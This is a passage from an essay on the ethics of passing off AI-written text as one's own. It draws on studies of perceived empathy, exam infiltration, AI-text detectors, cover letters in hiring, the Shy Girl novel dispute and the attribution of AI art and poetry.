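Dislike of machines cannot fully explain these reactions. Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023) reports that people thought a fictional friend who used AI to write to them had made less effort. According to The Decoder, help from another human harmed the friendship just as much. People want a friend's letter to be in the friend's own words, so a hired writer such as Clara is no better than a chatbot.

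Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, measured how far readers and writers differ. They gave each of 727 people in the United States a short description of someone writing with AI, and asked whether it was necessary to disclose this. Some participants imagined themselves as the reader and others as the writer. The text's purpose was to let readers evaluate the writer, as in a job application, or else to teach or entertain them. The descriptions also varied four things about the writing:

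- whether the writer could have produced something similar without AI;
- how much effort the writer put in;
- how deliberately the writer steered the AI; and
- how much of the AI's text the writer used directly.

Writers' odds of calling disclosure necessary were 79.7 per cent lower than readers'. For example, if 80 per cent of readers called it necessary (odds of four to one), about 45 per cent of writers would do so.

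But this figure applies to descriptions that were "low" on all four factors, and the gap depended heavily on how deliberately the writer steered the AI. When the steering was deliberate, readers were less likely to think disclosure necessary, while writers were, if anything, slightly more likely to think so. If the steering was deliberate and the other three factors stayed low, the study's coefficients imply that writers' odds of thinking disclosure necessary were only about 5 per cent lower than readers'. So the two groups disagree most when the writer leaves the direction to the AI, which is also when readers have the most to learn from disclosure.

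The amount of effort made no detectable difference. This is surprising because the Vanderbilt student complained specifically about a lack of effort. But the study did not include condolence letters or other personal messages, where effort may matter more than in a tutorial or a short story.

The study also asked whether disclosure was *necessary*, not what people assume without it. A reader may think that writers ought to disclose AI use but suspect that many don't, and silence won't deceive that reader. The Michigan experiments come closer to measuring what people assume, and they suggest that most readers take a personal message to be the sender's own work. So for now, a heartfelt message sent without comment usually implies that the sender wrote it. Writers who think disclosure is unnecessary can't appeal to a convention their readers don't share. A sender who isn't sure what the reader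 will assume, and keeps quiet because silence gets a warmer reply, is at best reckless.

### The same words under two labels

Psychologists have measured how much it matters to people that a human wrote to them. Matan Rubin and colleagues did so in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025. The research included nine studies with 6,282 participants in total, according to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*.

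In the first study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience. The researchers told some of them that an AI would reply, and others that another participant would. After 60 seconds, everyone received an AI-written reply. People who thought it came from a human found it more empathic. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, puts the difference at *d* = 0.34. Here *d* is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.34 means that a random person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the "AI" group about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. On a measure of mutual warmth and trust, *d* was 0.43.

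The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that the label made almost no difference when the researchers had prompted the AI to show that it understood the person's feelings, but mattered when the reply expressed shared feeling or concern. This makes sense, because a reply can show understanding by describing the problem accurately, but "I feel for you" is worth little if nobody feels anything.

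The researchers also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Many chose to wait because they expected a human to care more and to make them feel less lonely. Some waited just to have a human read what they had written, even though they would get no reply.

Later studies support the label effect only in part. Zhao repeated the first study with a different AI model and 272 participants, and found a somewhat larger effect on empathy (*d* = 0.47) and a slightly smaller one on warmth and trust (*d* = 0.37). *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports a much smaller effect. Participants rated advice to a friend facing a breakup, some of it written by people and some by GPT-4. The labels correctly identified the writer as a human or an AI.

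In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the four ratings. In the second, which had 500 people and repeated the label on every page, advice labelled as AI-written scored lower on overall quality (*d* = 0.26) and on sharing the reader's emotions (*d* = 0.21), but not significantly lower on understanding or concern. In both experiments, AI-written advice scored higher than human-written advice on every rating except shared emotion.

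The first experiment may have missed a small effect. Average ratings were lower under the AI label than under the human label in all eight comparisons, and the researchers excluded nearly a third of the participants because they could not recall their instructions. The tasks also differed, since Rubin's participants had told somebody about their own troubles and believed they were getting an answer, whereas Festor's judged advice meant for someone else. People probably mind a machine writing to a stranger less than a machine writing to them, but neither experiment tested this.

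In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) always told participants the truth about who had written the replies. Across four studies, people chose a human 57 to 62 per cent of the time but rated the AI's replies as more empathic. In the last study, 148 people described their own experiences and later received replies from the sources they had chosen. On average, then, people who picked a human gave up a reply they would probably have rated higher. About a quarter of the 148 picked the AI most of the time.

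One explanation for why people prefer human empathy, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, is that they value it for the time and attention the giver puts into it. But Wenger's participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may have answered as if the AI were a person. The human replies also came from strangers, so the study cannot show how a chatbot's letter would compare with one from a friend.

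An AI label seems to matter less when people judge an argument. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that AI-written messages about public policies moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Messages labelled as AI-written moved people about one point less than those labelled as human-written, a difference that was not statistically significant. An argument for a policy is more like the jam recipe in Daniel's letter, which works just as well whoever wrote it.

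### If the recipient never finds out

Suppose that Ruth's husband dies, and Daniel sends her a condolence letter that a chatbot wrote. It comforts her more than anything he could have written himself. She keeps it for ten years and dies without learning where it came from. It is hard to say how Daniel has harmed her, and there is an argument that he has not:

1. To harm someone is to make her life go worse for her than it would otherwise have gone.
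2. A person's life goes better or worse only through what she experiences.
3. Ruth's experiences were at least as good as they would have been if Daniel had written the letter himself.
4. So Daniel did not harm her.

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and suffering count, so a person's life can go worse only through her experiences. They can still object to most real cases, because people do find out. Suppose the chatbot's letter gives Ruth 3 more units of comfort than Daniel's own would have, and finding out would lower her comfort by 30 units. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the expected gain is 3 − 30*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 10 per cent. The case for deceiving her gets stronger as discovery becomes less likely, and if nobody will ever detect the fake, hedonists have no objection to make on her behalf.

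In Festor's first experiment, AI-written advice with a false human label scored highest for quality, at 4.13 out of 5. The same advice scored 3.91 with an honest label, and human-written advice with an honest label scored 3.64. The difference due to the labels was not statistically reliable. But if the ratings reflect how much comfort people would get, and nobody ever finds out, then the false label is the best choice on the view that only experience counts.

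A hedonist can answer that people should follow a general rule of honesty. People are bad at estimating the chance of discovery, especially when they want it to be low, and if many people deceived their friends this way, everyone would start to doubt sincere letters. This is a good reason to be honest, but it explains the harm by the effects on other people or by the risk of a discovery that Ruth never made.

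In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick challenged the idea that only experience matters. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Once inside, you would believe it was all really happening. Nozick thought people would have good reason not to plug in for life, because they want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality. Similarly, Ruth wants Daniel to care about her, not just seem to.

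Critics reply that people may refuse Nozick's experience machine because they distrust it or are attached to the life they already have. Someone who learned that their whole life had taken place inside such a machine might well choose to stay. This weakens Nozick's argument, but at most it shows that people do not value contact with reality above everything else, not that only experience counts.

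Rubin's experiments do not settle the question either. People who waited for a human to read their story may have wanted someone to read it, or just the comfort of believing that someone had. If they only wanted the comfort, a convincing lie would have worked just as well. But if they learned that nobody had read it, many would surely feel they had not got what they waited for.

On a view closer to Nozick's, a life goes better when a person's beliefs and attachments fit the facts. Ruth is grateful to Daniel for finding the words himself, which he didn't do, so her gratitude is partly misplaced. How much this harms her depends on what else she has got wrong. If Daniel was grieving too, and spent an hour telling the chatbot about her husband, she is right that he cares and wrong only about who chose the words. If he felt nothing and typed a single line, she is also wrong about the friendship,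 and the harm is much greater even if the letter is identical. This may explain why people react differently when they learn that a partner has used AI, since they don't know which of these situations they are in.

This view has its own difficulty, because it must weigh a false belief against real comfort and there is no agreed way to do that. For a widow in the first weeks of grief, the comfort could easily matter more, at least if Daniel does care about her. In that case, he would have made her life better overall while deceiving her.

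Another answer is that Daniel can wrong Ruth without harming her. Someone who secretly reads your diary and never tells anybody has wronged you, even if your life goes on as before. Daniel also decided for Ruth that she would have a false belief about something a friend did for her, when she was entitled to assume he had written the letter. This answer seems the most secure because it does not depend on any theory of what makes a life go well. It will not persuade someone who thinks an act can be wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off, but that person also has to explain what is wrong with reading the diary.

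Daniel could avoid the problem by telling Ruth that he had help with the words, though the letter might lose some of its effect. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a study of 261 people, found that disclosure generally made writers seem less caring and trustworthy, especially in social and emotional writing. The size of this effect depended partly on whether readers could still see the human's effort and intentions. Vanderbilt's small print named only the machine, but Daniel could tell Ruth which memories of her husband were his own, and that he had asked for help because he could not find the words for them.

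## The student essay and the job application: work read as evidence of ability

Ruth would keep a letter from Daniel for years, but as a geography teacher she marked thousands of essays and kept hardly any. She already knew why rivers flood, so when she asked thirty pupils to explain it, she wanted to find out which of them could. A school essay is valuable almost entirely as evidence of what a pupil can do, and it provides that evidence only if the pupil wrote it.

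A better essay can therefore be worse evidence of a student's ability. If Daniel writes his own essay and gets a C, his teacher, Ruth, learns roughly what he understands and where he goes wrong. If he hands in one by his older sister, who studies hydrology, it may explain floods far better and deserve an A. But his sister would have written the same essay whether or not Daniel understood floods, so Ruth learns nothing from it about his grasp of geography, and she will probably stop helping him with the part he finds hard.

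### Thirty-three students who did not exist

In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues tested whether markers at the University of Reading, in England, would notice work that no student had done. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024) reports that they created accounts for 33 invented psychology students and used the accounts to enter 63 submissions in five online exams. Real students, who took the exams at home, entered 1,134. GPT-4, a leading AI model at the time, wrote all the invented students' answers from a standard prompt. The researchers removed any reference lists and adjusted the formatting of the essays, but did not otherwise edit the text. The university did not allow AI in exams, and the markers did not know about the test.

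The markers flagged four of the 63 submissions as suspicious and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. The undetected submissions scored, on average, just over five percentage points higher than real students' work, or about half the width of a British degree class. Only 16 per cent of real students beat the median AI mark in their module. The AI did worse than the students in the one final-year module, but there were only three submissions there, so this may have been chance.

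For these markers, the other 59 submissions were perfect fakes. But the markers had no detection software, and universities had barely begun to prepare for AI. Some of the real students had probably used AI too, so the test may partly have compared AI with AI. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the test is better evidence of how easily an exam can fail than of how well today's AI would do.

### The best possible detector

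Software may do better than a busy marker, but there is a mathematical limit to what any detector can achieve from the text alone. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains it with two imaginary lotteries. One draws a text from everything people might write, and the other from everything an AI might write. Let P_H(x) and P_A(x) be the chances that the human and AI lotteries produce a particular text x. The total variation distance between them is

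TV = ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if the lotteries are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

Suppose half the essays come from people and half from AI. A detector that knew both lotteries exactly would do best by choosing, for each text, the source more likely to produce it. It would be right with probability

½ Σ max(P_H(x), P_A(x)) = ½(1 + TV).

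The two sides are equal because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them, and each lottery's probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose only two essays are possible, a tidy one and a rambling one. The AI produces the tidy essay 60 per cent of the time, and people produce it 40 per cent of the time. TV is then ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so the best detector is right 60 per cent of the time. It labels every tidy essay AI-written and every rambling one human. In a class of 200 where half had used AI, it would wrongly accuse 40 of the 100 honest students.

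If people and AI were equally likely to produce the tidy essay, the total variation distance (TV) would be 0 and no detector could do better than chance. Yet 100 of the 200 students would still have written their own essays. TV compares two collections of texts and does not describe how any one essay was written, which a saved draft or a witness could still reveal.

The students' own essays would also be better evidence of ability than the AI's. If an AI imitated the whole class perfectly, C essays included, a strong student's own essay would still usually be better than a weak student's, but the quality of an AI essay would not depend on which student handed it in. A teacher who saw only the pile of essays would find nothing wrong, even though the marks for the AI's half had no connection with the students who received them.

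Nobody knows the real value of TV, and it varies because people write differently at different ages, in different subjects and in a second language, and an AI's writing depends on the model and the prompt. Schnell also points out that longer texts can contain more evidence. The formula therefore implies only that no detector can recover information that isn't in the text, not that detection must fail.

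### What a flag is worth

Teachers usually use detectors in classes where AI-written and human-written essays are not evenly split. Schnell imagines a detector that catches 95 per cent of AI-written essays and clears 95 per cent of human ones. Out of 10,000 essays, of which 1 per cent are AI-written, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495. A flagged essay then has only a 16 per cent chance of being AI-written. If half the essays were AI-written, the chance would be 95 per cent. So a teacher who doesn't know how common cheating is cannot tell how likely a flagged essay is to be AI-written.

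Early detectors were much worse than this for some writers. Schnell describes a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays as AI-written. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6 per cent. Several detectors relied on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words. ChatGPT's changes therefore made the essays look more human. A later study of essays from a graduate admissions test found near-perfect detection and no such bias, but its detectors were built for that test.

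OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* still advises teachers that detectors do not work. The company says the detector it tried to build labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. This advice now looks too sweeping for text that an AI wrote from start to finish. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a test of two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays from before ChatGPT's release. Almost any flag on these essays had to be a false alarm, and both detectors rarely labelled them "AI". In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the same two detectors made no mistakes on 200 human texts and caught every AI text in a small sample from recent models.

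The companies that sell detectors make stronger claims. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists some of them, including GPTZero's marketing claim that it wrongly flags just 0.08 per cent of human texts. If that rate held in Schnell's class with 1 per cent cheating, and the detector still caught 95 of the 100 AI-written essays, it would accuse about eight honest students, and 92 per cent of its flags would be correct.

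A test on 200 texts is too small to confirm such a low rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of human texts would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of 200 human texts. In Schnell's class, it would flag about 148 honest students and 95 dishonest ones. The test also used research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles rather than student essays.

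Detectors are less reliable on text they label "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. In the admissions study, GPTZero's false alarms became about ten times as common when the researchers counted "mixed" labels as AI use and accepted lower-confidence results. Applicants also send several essays, which raises their risk of a false flag. If each essay has a 1 per cent chance of being falsely flagged, and the errors are independent, someone who sends five has nearly a 5 per cent chance of at least one false flag. A college can protect honest applicants by acting only on high-confidence "AI" labels, but then it will mostly catch people who did not edit the AI's text.

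### How honest applicants lose

Honest people can also lose when nobody accuses them of anything. In a theory the economist Michael Spence published in 1973, a signal of ability works when it is easier for able people to produce than for others. If a good job application takes a strong candidate an hour and a weak one a day, mostly strong candidates will write one.

Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and 40 of them are strong applicants. Before AI, 32 of the strong applicants and only six of the weak ones write a good letter. With AI, 48 of the weak applicants send a good letter, while the strong applicants still write their own.

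| | Good letters from the 40 strong applicants | Good letters from the 60 weak applicants | Chance that a good letter comes from a strong applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 32 | 6 | 84% |
| After AI | 32 | 48 | 40% |

Before AI, an employer who picks ten applicants at random from those with good letters hires about eight strong workers, and a strong applicant with a good letter has a 26 per cent chance of a job. After AI, the same method yields only four strong workers. The employer now learns nothing from a good letter, because 40 per cent of the applicants with good letters are strong, the same share as among all applicants. The employer may as well choose at random from everyone, which gives each applicant a 10 per cent chance. The chances of the 32 strong applicants who already had good letters have fallen by more than half, though they have done nothing differently and the employer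 has detected no borrowed letters.

This harm can outlast the deception. At first, the employer expects eight strong workers and gets four, so the weak applicants' letters have misled the employer about ability. Once the employer learns that each letter has only a 40 per cent chance of coming from a strong applicant, the letters no longer mislead. But strong applicants still can't use their letters to prove what they can do. Fake product reviews can hurt honest sellers in a similar way.

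Strong applicants could try to stand out by submitting more work, but this may cost them more than AI saves. Vaccari (2026) argues this with a mathematical model in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*. In a simplified version, suppose that being taken for a strong applicant is worth $30, and that each page of a work sample costs a weak applicant $10 of effort and a strong one $5. A weak applicant would spend $30 to match a three-page sample and gain nothing, so a strong one can stand out for $15. If AI cuts the costs to $2 and $1.50 a page, a sample must run to 15 pages to deter weak applicants, which costs a strong one $22.50. The employer can still tell the two groups apart, but the strong applicants are worse off.

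### Evidence from hiring

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief letter. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each letter engaged with the job.

Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding about $26 less, on jobs with bids of $30 to $250. The average applicant took less than a minute and a half to read the advertisement and write the letter, but workers who spent longer wrote more tailored letters and, if hired, more often finished the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, the same improvement in a letter helped only as much as bidding about $15 less, and better letters no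 longer predicted good work. Letters from the site's AI tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which letters carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers who needed to charge more suffered most. Employers were about as well off, because they paid lower wages to the weaker workers they hired. The simulation probably overstates what had happened by 2024, since employers were still giving letters some weight.

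Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website before and after it introduced its AI tool in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52 per cent after the introduction. It also weakened for letters whose senders had not used the tool, as one would expect if other people's use of AI harms honest writers. But the researchers could not see whether those senders had used ChatGPT instead, so some of them may not have been honest writers.

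Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake but don't help newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or total hiring over about five months. This is consistent with strong applicants losing out, since the same number of jobs can go to different people. But the lack of change in wages is evidence against one result of the simulation, a 5 per cent fall in wages, at least in the short run.

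In a Dutch experiment, AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak applicants but did not get them more interviews. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 students to write cover letters to one of four large companies, and let some of them use ChatGPT. Company recruiters, who did not know which students had used it, gave the ChatGPT-assisted letters higher marks on average, and the weaker applicants gained most. But the recruiters cared mainly about clarity and the applicant's reasons for wanting the job, and ChatGPT improved neither. The students used an early version, GPT-3.5, so newer models may well do better. In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at telling which letters had involved AI.

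These studies mix two problems. Employers may not know who used AI, and the letters may also be weaker evidence of ability. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, separated the two by telling evaluators which pitches had involved ChatGPT. Each of 343 people wrote a job application or business pitch in a field they knew and another in a field they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. The 801 evaluators judged which writers were experienced. Their errors still grew by 4 to 9 per cent when the writers could use ChatGPT. Disclosure prevented deception about the use of AI, but the writing still gave evaluators less information about experience than it had without ChatGPT.

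But ChatGPT made the evaluators *more* accurate when the writers came from countries where English is not a main language. It helped the experts in this group more than the non-experts, perhaps because people who knew their field's English vocabulary could guide it better. So whether AI makes writing better or worse evidence of ability depends on whether it helps strong candidates more than weak ones.

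### "It's only a tool"

Whether using a tool is deceptive depends on which ability the reader will infer from the work, and whether the tool supplied that ability. Using a spelling checker is harmless in a geography essay but cheating in a spelling test, and a calculator is fine in physics but not in a test of mental arithmetic. Students who use AI often compare it to a spelling checker, which nobody regards as a co-author, but calling AI a tool doesn't settle whether using it is deceptive.

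Whether a student's use of AI deceives the reader depends partly on the rules, because they determine what the reader may assume. Suppose Daniel's college bans all AI, and he uses it only to correct the commas in his essay on floods. He has broken the rule, and if he signs a statement that he had no help, he has lied. But the essay is still good evidence of his knowledge of geography. If the college allows any use of AI and he hands in whatever a single prompt produces, he has deceived nobody, but his teacher learns almost nothing about what he knows. The college would need a different assignment to find that out.

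Job applications seldom come with such rules. In 2021 employers had good reason to assume that applicants wrote their own letters, but they have less reason to as more employers learn how many applicants use AI. An applicant who gets AI help with a cover letter today may therefore deceive the employer less than a student deceives an examiner by getting the same help in an exam that forbids it. The applicant is still responsible for what the letter says. Someone who had never heard of the company is lying if they send a letter saying they have followed its work for years, even if the AI wrote that sentence.

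Some students argue that they will have AI throughout their working lives, so exams should let them use it. Scarfe and colleagues partly agree, and expect assessment to make room for AI. The students' argument is a good reason to change the rules, but it doesn't excuse a student who secretly breaks them while the examiner assumes that everyone is working alone. Changing the rules is also difficult. If every student had been able to hand in an answer as good as GPT-4's, many of the marks at Reading would have bunched near the top, and the exam would have done little to separate strong students from weak ones.

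An exam that allowed AI would have to measure what people add to the AI's work. Some evidence suggests this is possible. On Freelancer.com, most workers sent AI drafts with little or no editing, but Cui and colleagues found that the same worker was more likely to get a job offer after spending longer editing. This is a correlation, and it may arise because workers take more trouble over jobs that suit them.

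*Who Wrote This?* describes how Schnell used AI in writing it. A model connected the question to statistical decision theory, suggested structures and drafted some passages. Schnell chose the problem, corrected mistakes, rewrote most sections and took responsibility for the result. A reader who wants to understand detectors hardly needs to know this, but anyone who used the paper to judge Schnell's knowledge of statistics would, even though the formulas are correct either way.

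### Asking the writer

When the text is not enough to establish who wrote it, Schnell recommends looking for better evidence instead of a more confident detector. A teacher can ask why a student chose an example, then change an assumption and ask what follows. Each answer can suggest the next question, whereas a detector has only the finished text. However, nervous or less fluent students may do badly in these conversations even if they understand the material.

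The teacher also needs to know who is answering. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had people chat by text with a human and an AI and say which was which. When three AI systems were given suitable prompts, people were no better than chance at picking the human. These were short conversations, not exams, but a student who answers questions by text from home could pass them on to a chatbot. OpenAI suggests that teachers ask students to share their ChatGPT conversations. This helps with honest students, but a dishonest student can leave some out.

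Employers can watch candidates do a sample of the work, which is Vaccari's example of evidence that AI cannot easily replace. This makes sense for a permanent post, but less on Freelancer.com, where the average winning bid was around $110 and applications per job rose from 29 to 63 after ChatGPT. Supervising a trial for each applicant would cost more than the job itself, which helps explain why employers turned to reputation scores.

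An interview or a trial may still not show who wrote the original text. Suppose Daniel hands in an AI-written essay and then answers all of Ruth's questions about floods brilliantly in person. He has deceived her about the essay, and she may well punish him for it. But she wanted to know whether he understood floods, and his answers are better evidence of that than an honest essay would have been.

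## Songs, pictures and novels by AI presented as human work

Many readers were angry in early 2026 when they came to suspect that an AI had written much of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard. Yet few people buy a horror novel to test the novelist's ability, the way a teacher sets an essay to test a student's. They buy it to be frightened, and whether it frightens them doesn't depend on who wrote it.

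### The dispute over *Shy Girl*

Ballard published the book herself in February 2025. It is about a woman in debt who agrees to live as a rich man's pet. According to Wikipedia's article *Shy Girl*, it had more than 4,900 ratings on Goodreads, averaging 3.52 stars. Hachette, one of the largest publishers in the United States, bought the rights, brought out a British edition in November 2025 and planned an American one for spring 2026. Futurism reports British sales of 1,800 print copies.

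Some readers thought the prose of *Shy Girl* read like a chatbot's. In January 2026 a Reddit post listed what its writer took to be the marks of AI, and a two-and-a-half-hour video making the same case had 1.2 million views by March. According to Somers (2026), in *Hachette Cancels 'Shy Girl' For Being AI Generated*, The New York Times then gave Hachette evidence that AI had largely written the novel. A day later, according to The Washington Times (2026), Hachette cancelled the American edition. It also stopped selling the British one. The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books* repeats The New York Times's view that this appears to be the first commercial novel that a major publisher has withdrawn over evidence of AI use.

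Hachette said it had investigated at length, but reports differ on how firm its conclusion was. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to "strong suspicions of AI use". The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*, citing the Times, says Hachette concluded that AI had generated large portions of the book.

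Ballard denies using AI. According to The Drey Dossier's *91 Percent Human*, she told the Times by email that an acquaintance hired to edit the self-published version had used AI on it without telling her. She also said she couldn't go into detail because she was taking legal action.

Much of the public evidence came from Pangram, one of the two commercial detectors that did well on old admissions essays. The Drey Dossier's *The Shy Girl AI Scandal Is Way Worse* describes how Thad McIlroy, a publishing consultant, sent the company a copy of the novel and got back a result of 78.4 per cent AI-generated. Pangram's chief executive had scanned another copy with almost the same result. The newsletter objects to how the two men got their copies, but this doesn't affect the result if the copies match the published text. The agreement between the scans is weak evidence that the figure is right, because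 the same detector run twice on the same text should give the same answer even if that answer is wrong.

The detector's accuracy matters more. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram and other commercial products. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* quotes this University of Chicago study as finding "essentially zero" false positives and false negatives on longer passages. Jane Friedman, who writes about the book trade, reports that the Authors Guild and most authors still don't trust detectors. She also points out that readers raised the suspicion before anyone ran a scan.

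The scans are reasonable evidence that AI wrote some of the text, and Ballard's account allows for that. But the scans can't show who used AI, and nobody has publicly established who did or whether Ballard knew.

Those are the facts that matter under the intent-based account of deception. A novelist's byline implies that she chose the words. If Ballard's account is correct, an editor deceived her by hiding the use of AI, and she deceived nobody, although her byline misled readers about some of the words. If she knew, she deceived both Hachette and its customers. What she knew matters less under the effect-based account. Whether or not she knew, the byline made readers more confident that a person had written the whole book than they would have been with all the available evidence, provided that this evidence includes a scan anybody could have ordered. Van Meegeren's resin raised the same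 question about what counts as available evidence.

Publishers buy self-published novels largely because of the talk about them online, so McIlroy wrote on his blog that it "strains credulity" to imagine nobody at Hachette had seen the discussion. If he is right, Hachette went on selling the book under a byline it had some reason to doubt. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that publishers that restrict AI tend to be taking a market position rather than acting purely on principle, and that Hachette became concerned only after readers pushed back.

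### Can people tell?

The writer Andrea Bartz took the affair to show that readers "want books by humans, not machines". Even if they do, people are poor at identifying human work, and were long before chatbots. In the 1960s the engineer Michael Noll tested people on computer graphics in the style of the painter Piet Mondrian. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn recalls in *Just Fake! Why Generative AI Art is a Myth*, on the Blog of the APA, that only a minority could tell the computer's picture from Mondrian's, and that most people preferred the computer's.

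In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed a test that a popular blog ran in 2024. The blog posted 50 pictures, 24 by people and 26 by AI, and asked its readers which were which. The organiser had left out AI pictures with obvious faults, such as malformed hands. More than 11,000 people took part, and their median score was 60 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

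At the end, people named their favourite picture. Among the 9,152 who had also judged that picture, 76.6 per cent thought a human had made it. Other people looking at the same pictures thought so only 54.6 per cent of the time. To check that this was not due to a few trusting people or a few convincing pictures, Chen and colleagues fitted the model

JudgedHuman_ij = β · Favourite_ij + α_i + γ_j + ε_ij,

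where i is a person and j a picture. Favourite_ij is 1 if the picture is that person's favourite and 0 if not. The term α_i allows for people who call most things human, γ_j for pictures that look human to nearly everyone, and ε_ij for whatever remains. The estimate of β was 22.1 percentage points, so people were that much more likely to credit a human with a picture when it was their favourite. The effect was positive for every one of the 50 pictures and almost the same size for AI pictures as for human ones.

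Liking a picture therefore did not help people tell who had made it. If anything, they were easier to fool about the picture they liked best. Based on the published figures, AI had made about half of the favourites that people believed were human work, compared with about 42 per cent of all the pictures they called human.

Respondents also said what they thought of AI art in general, on a five-point scale. The two ends of the scale compare like this:

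| | Most negative about AI art | Most positive about AI art |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI picture as their favourite | 47% | 60% |
| Believed a human had made it, if they did | 80% | 56% |
| Judged correctly across all pictures | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| Extra chance of calling a picture human if it was their favourite | 24.8 points | 16.6 points |

People who loathed AI art were slightly better at spotting it than its admirers were. But nearly half of the people who loathed it still picked an AI picture as their favourite, and most of those who did were sure that a person had made it.

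Chen and colleagues warn that liking a picture may lead people to believe a human made it, rather than the reverse, or that each may influence the other. Someone moved by a picture may reason that only a person could have made it, which is the inference the paper's title refers to. A picture that seems full of intention may also lead viewers both to like it and to credit it to a human. Some people may also just want their answers to agree, particularly as they named their favourite after making all their guesses.

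A second data set reversed that order. Porter and Machery had asked 230 people to rate each of ten poems and then say whether a human or an AI had written it. Five were by poets from Chaucer to the present, and five were ChatGPT's imitations of other poets. Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale went with a chance of calling the poem human that was 11.5 percentage points higher. But the AI poems were rated higher on average, at 5.30 against 4.18, so readers who judged authorship by quality were more likely to guess wrong.

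Reversing the order does not settle the direction of influence, since people may form a suspicion about a poem before they rate it. The respondents to the picture test were also not typical, because they were readers of one blog who had chosen to take it, and its organiser had deliberately picked hard pictures.

When people explained in writing why they thought a poem was by a human or an AI, those who used words such as "generic", "soulless" or "boring" attributed it to an AI 93 per cent of the time. Readers who found *Shy Girl* shallow were therefore likely to suspect AI whether or not it was involved. The scans and Ballard's statement about her editor later supported their suspicion, but an honest writer of dull prose could face the same accusation without any such evidence.

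### What a label does to the same poem

To test how beliefs about authorship affect how much people like poems, Porter and Machery randomly assigned another 466 people to be told that either named poets or an AI program had written the ten poems. Those told that poets wrote them rated the poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale than those told that an AI did.

The 0.81-point difference is substantial for a label, but some of it may be due to fame, because the human label gave a poet's name, often a famous one. Koestler would have predicted such an effect for any well-known name. A fairer test would compare the labels "an AI program" and "an unknown person".

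The label also affected ratings less than the poem itself did. With no label, readers rated the AI poems 1.12 points higher. If the label has the same effect on every poem, a poem labelled as AI would still score about 0.3 points higher than a human poem with its author's name on it. This may reflect present-day readers' taste for easy verse, and it concerns only ten poems and an old version of ChatGPT.

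Chen and colleagues review other experiments that agree with the label result. People rated a painting as less beautiful, less profound and worth less when researchers told them that AI had made it. They did so even when they said they could not tell it from human work, and they also lowered their ratings if they learned about the AI only after giving a first rating.

An AI label does not always lower a work's price, though. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold the *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy* after announcing that an artificial intelligence had created it. Part of the algorithm appeared where the signature would normally go. Misselhorn notes that the picture sold for $432,500, against an estimate of at most $10,000. Christie's had never offered such a picture before, so buyers were paying for its AI origin.

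### Is it reasonable to prefer human work?

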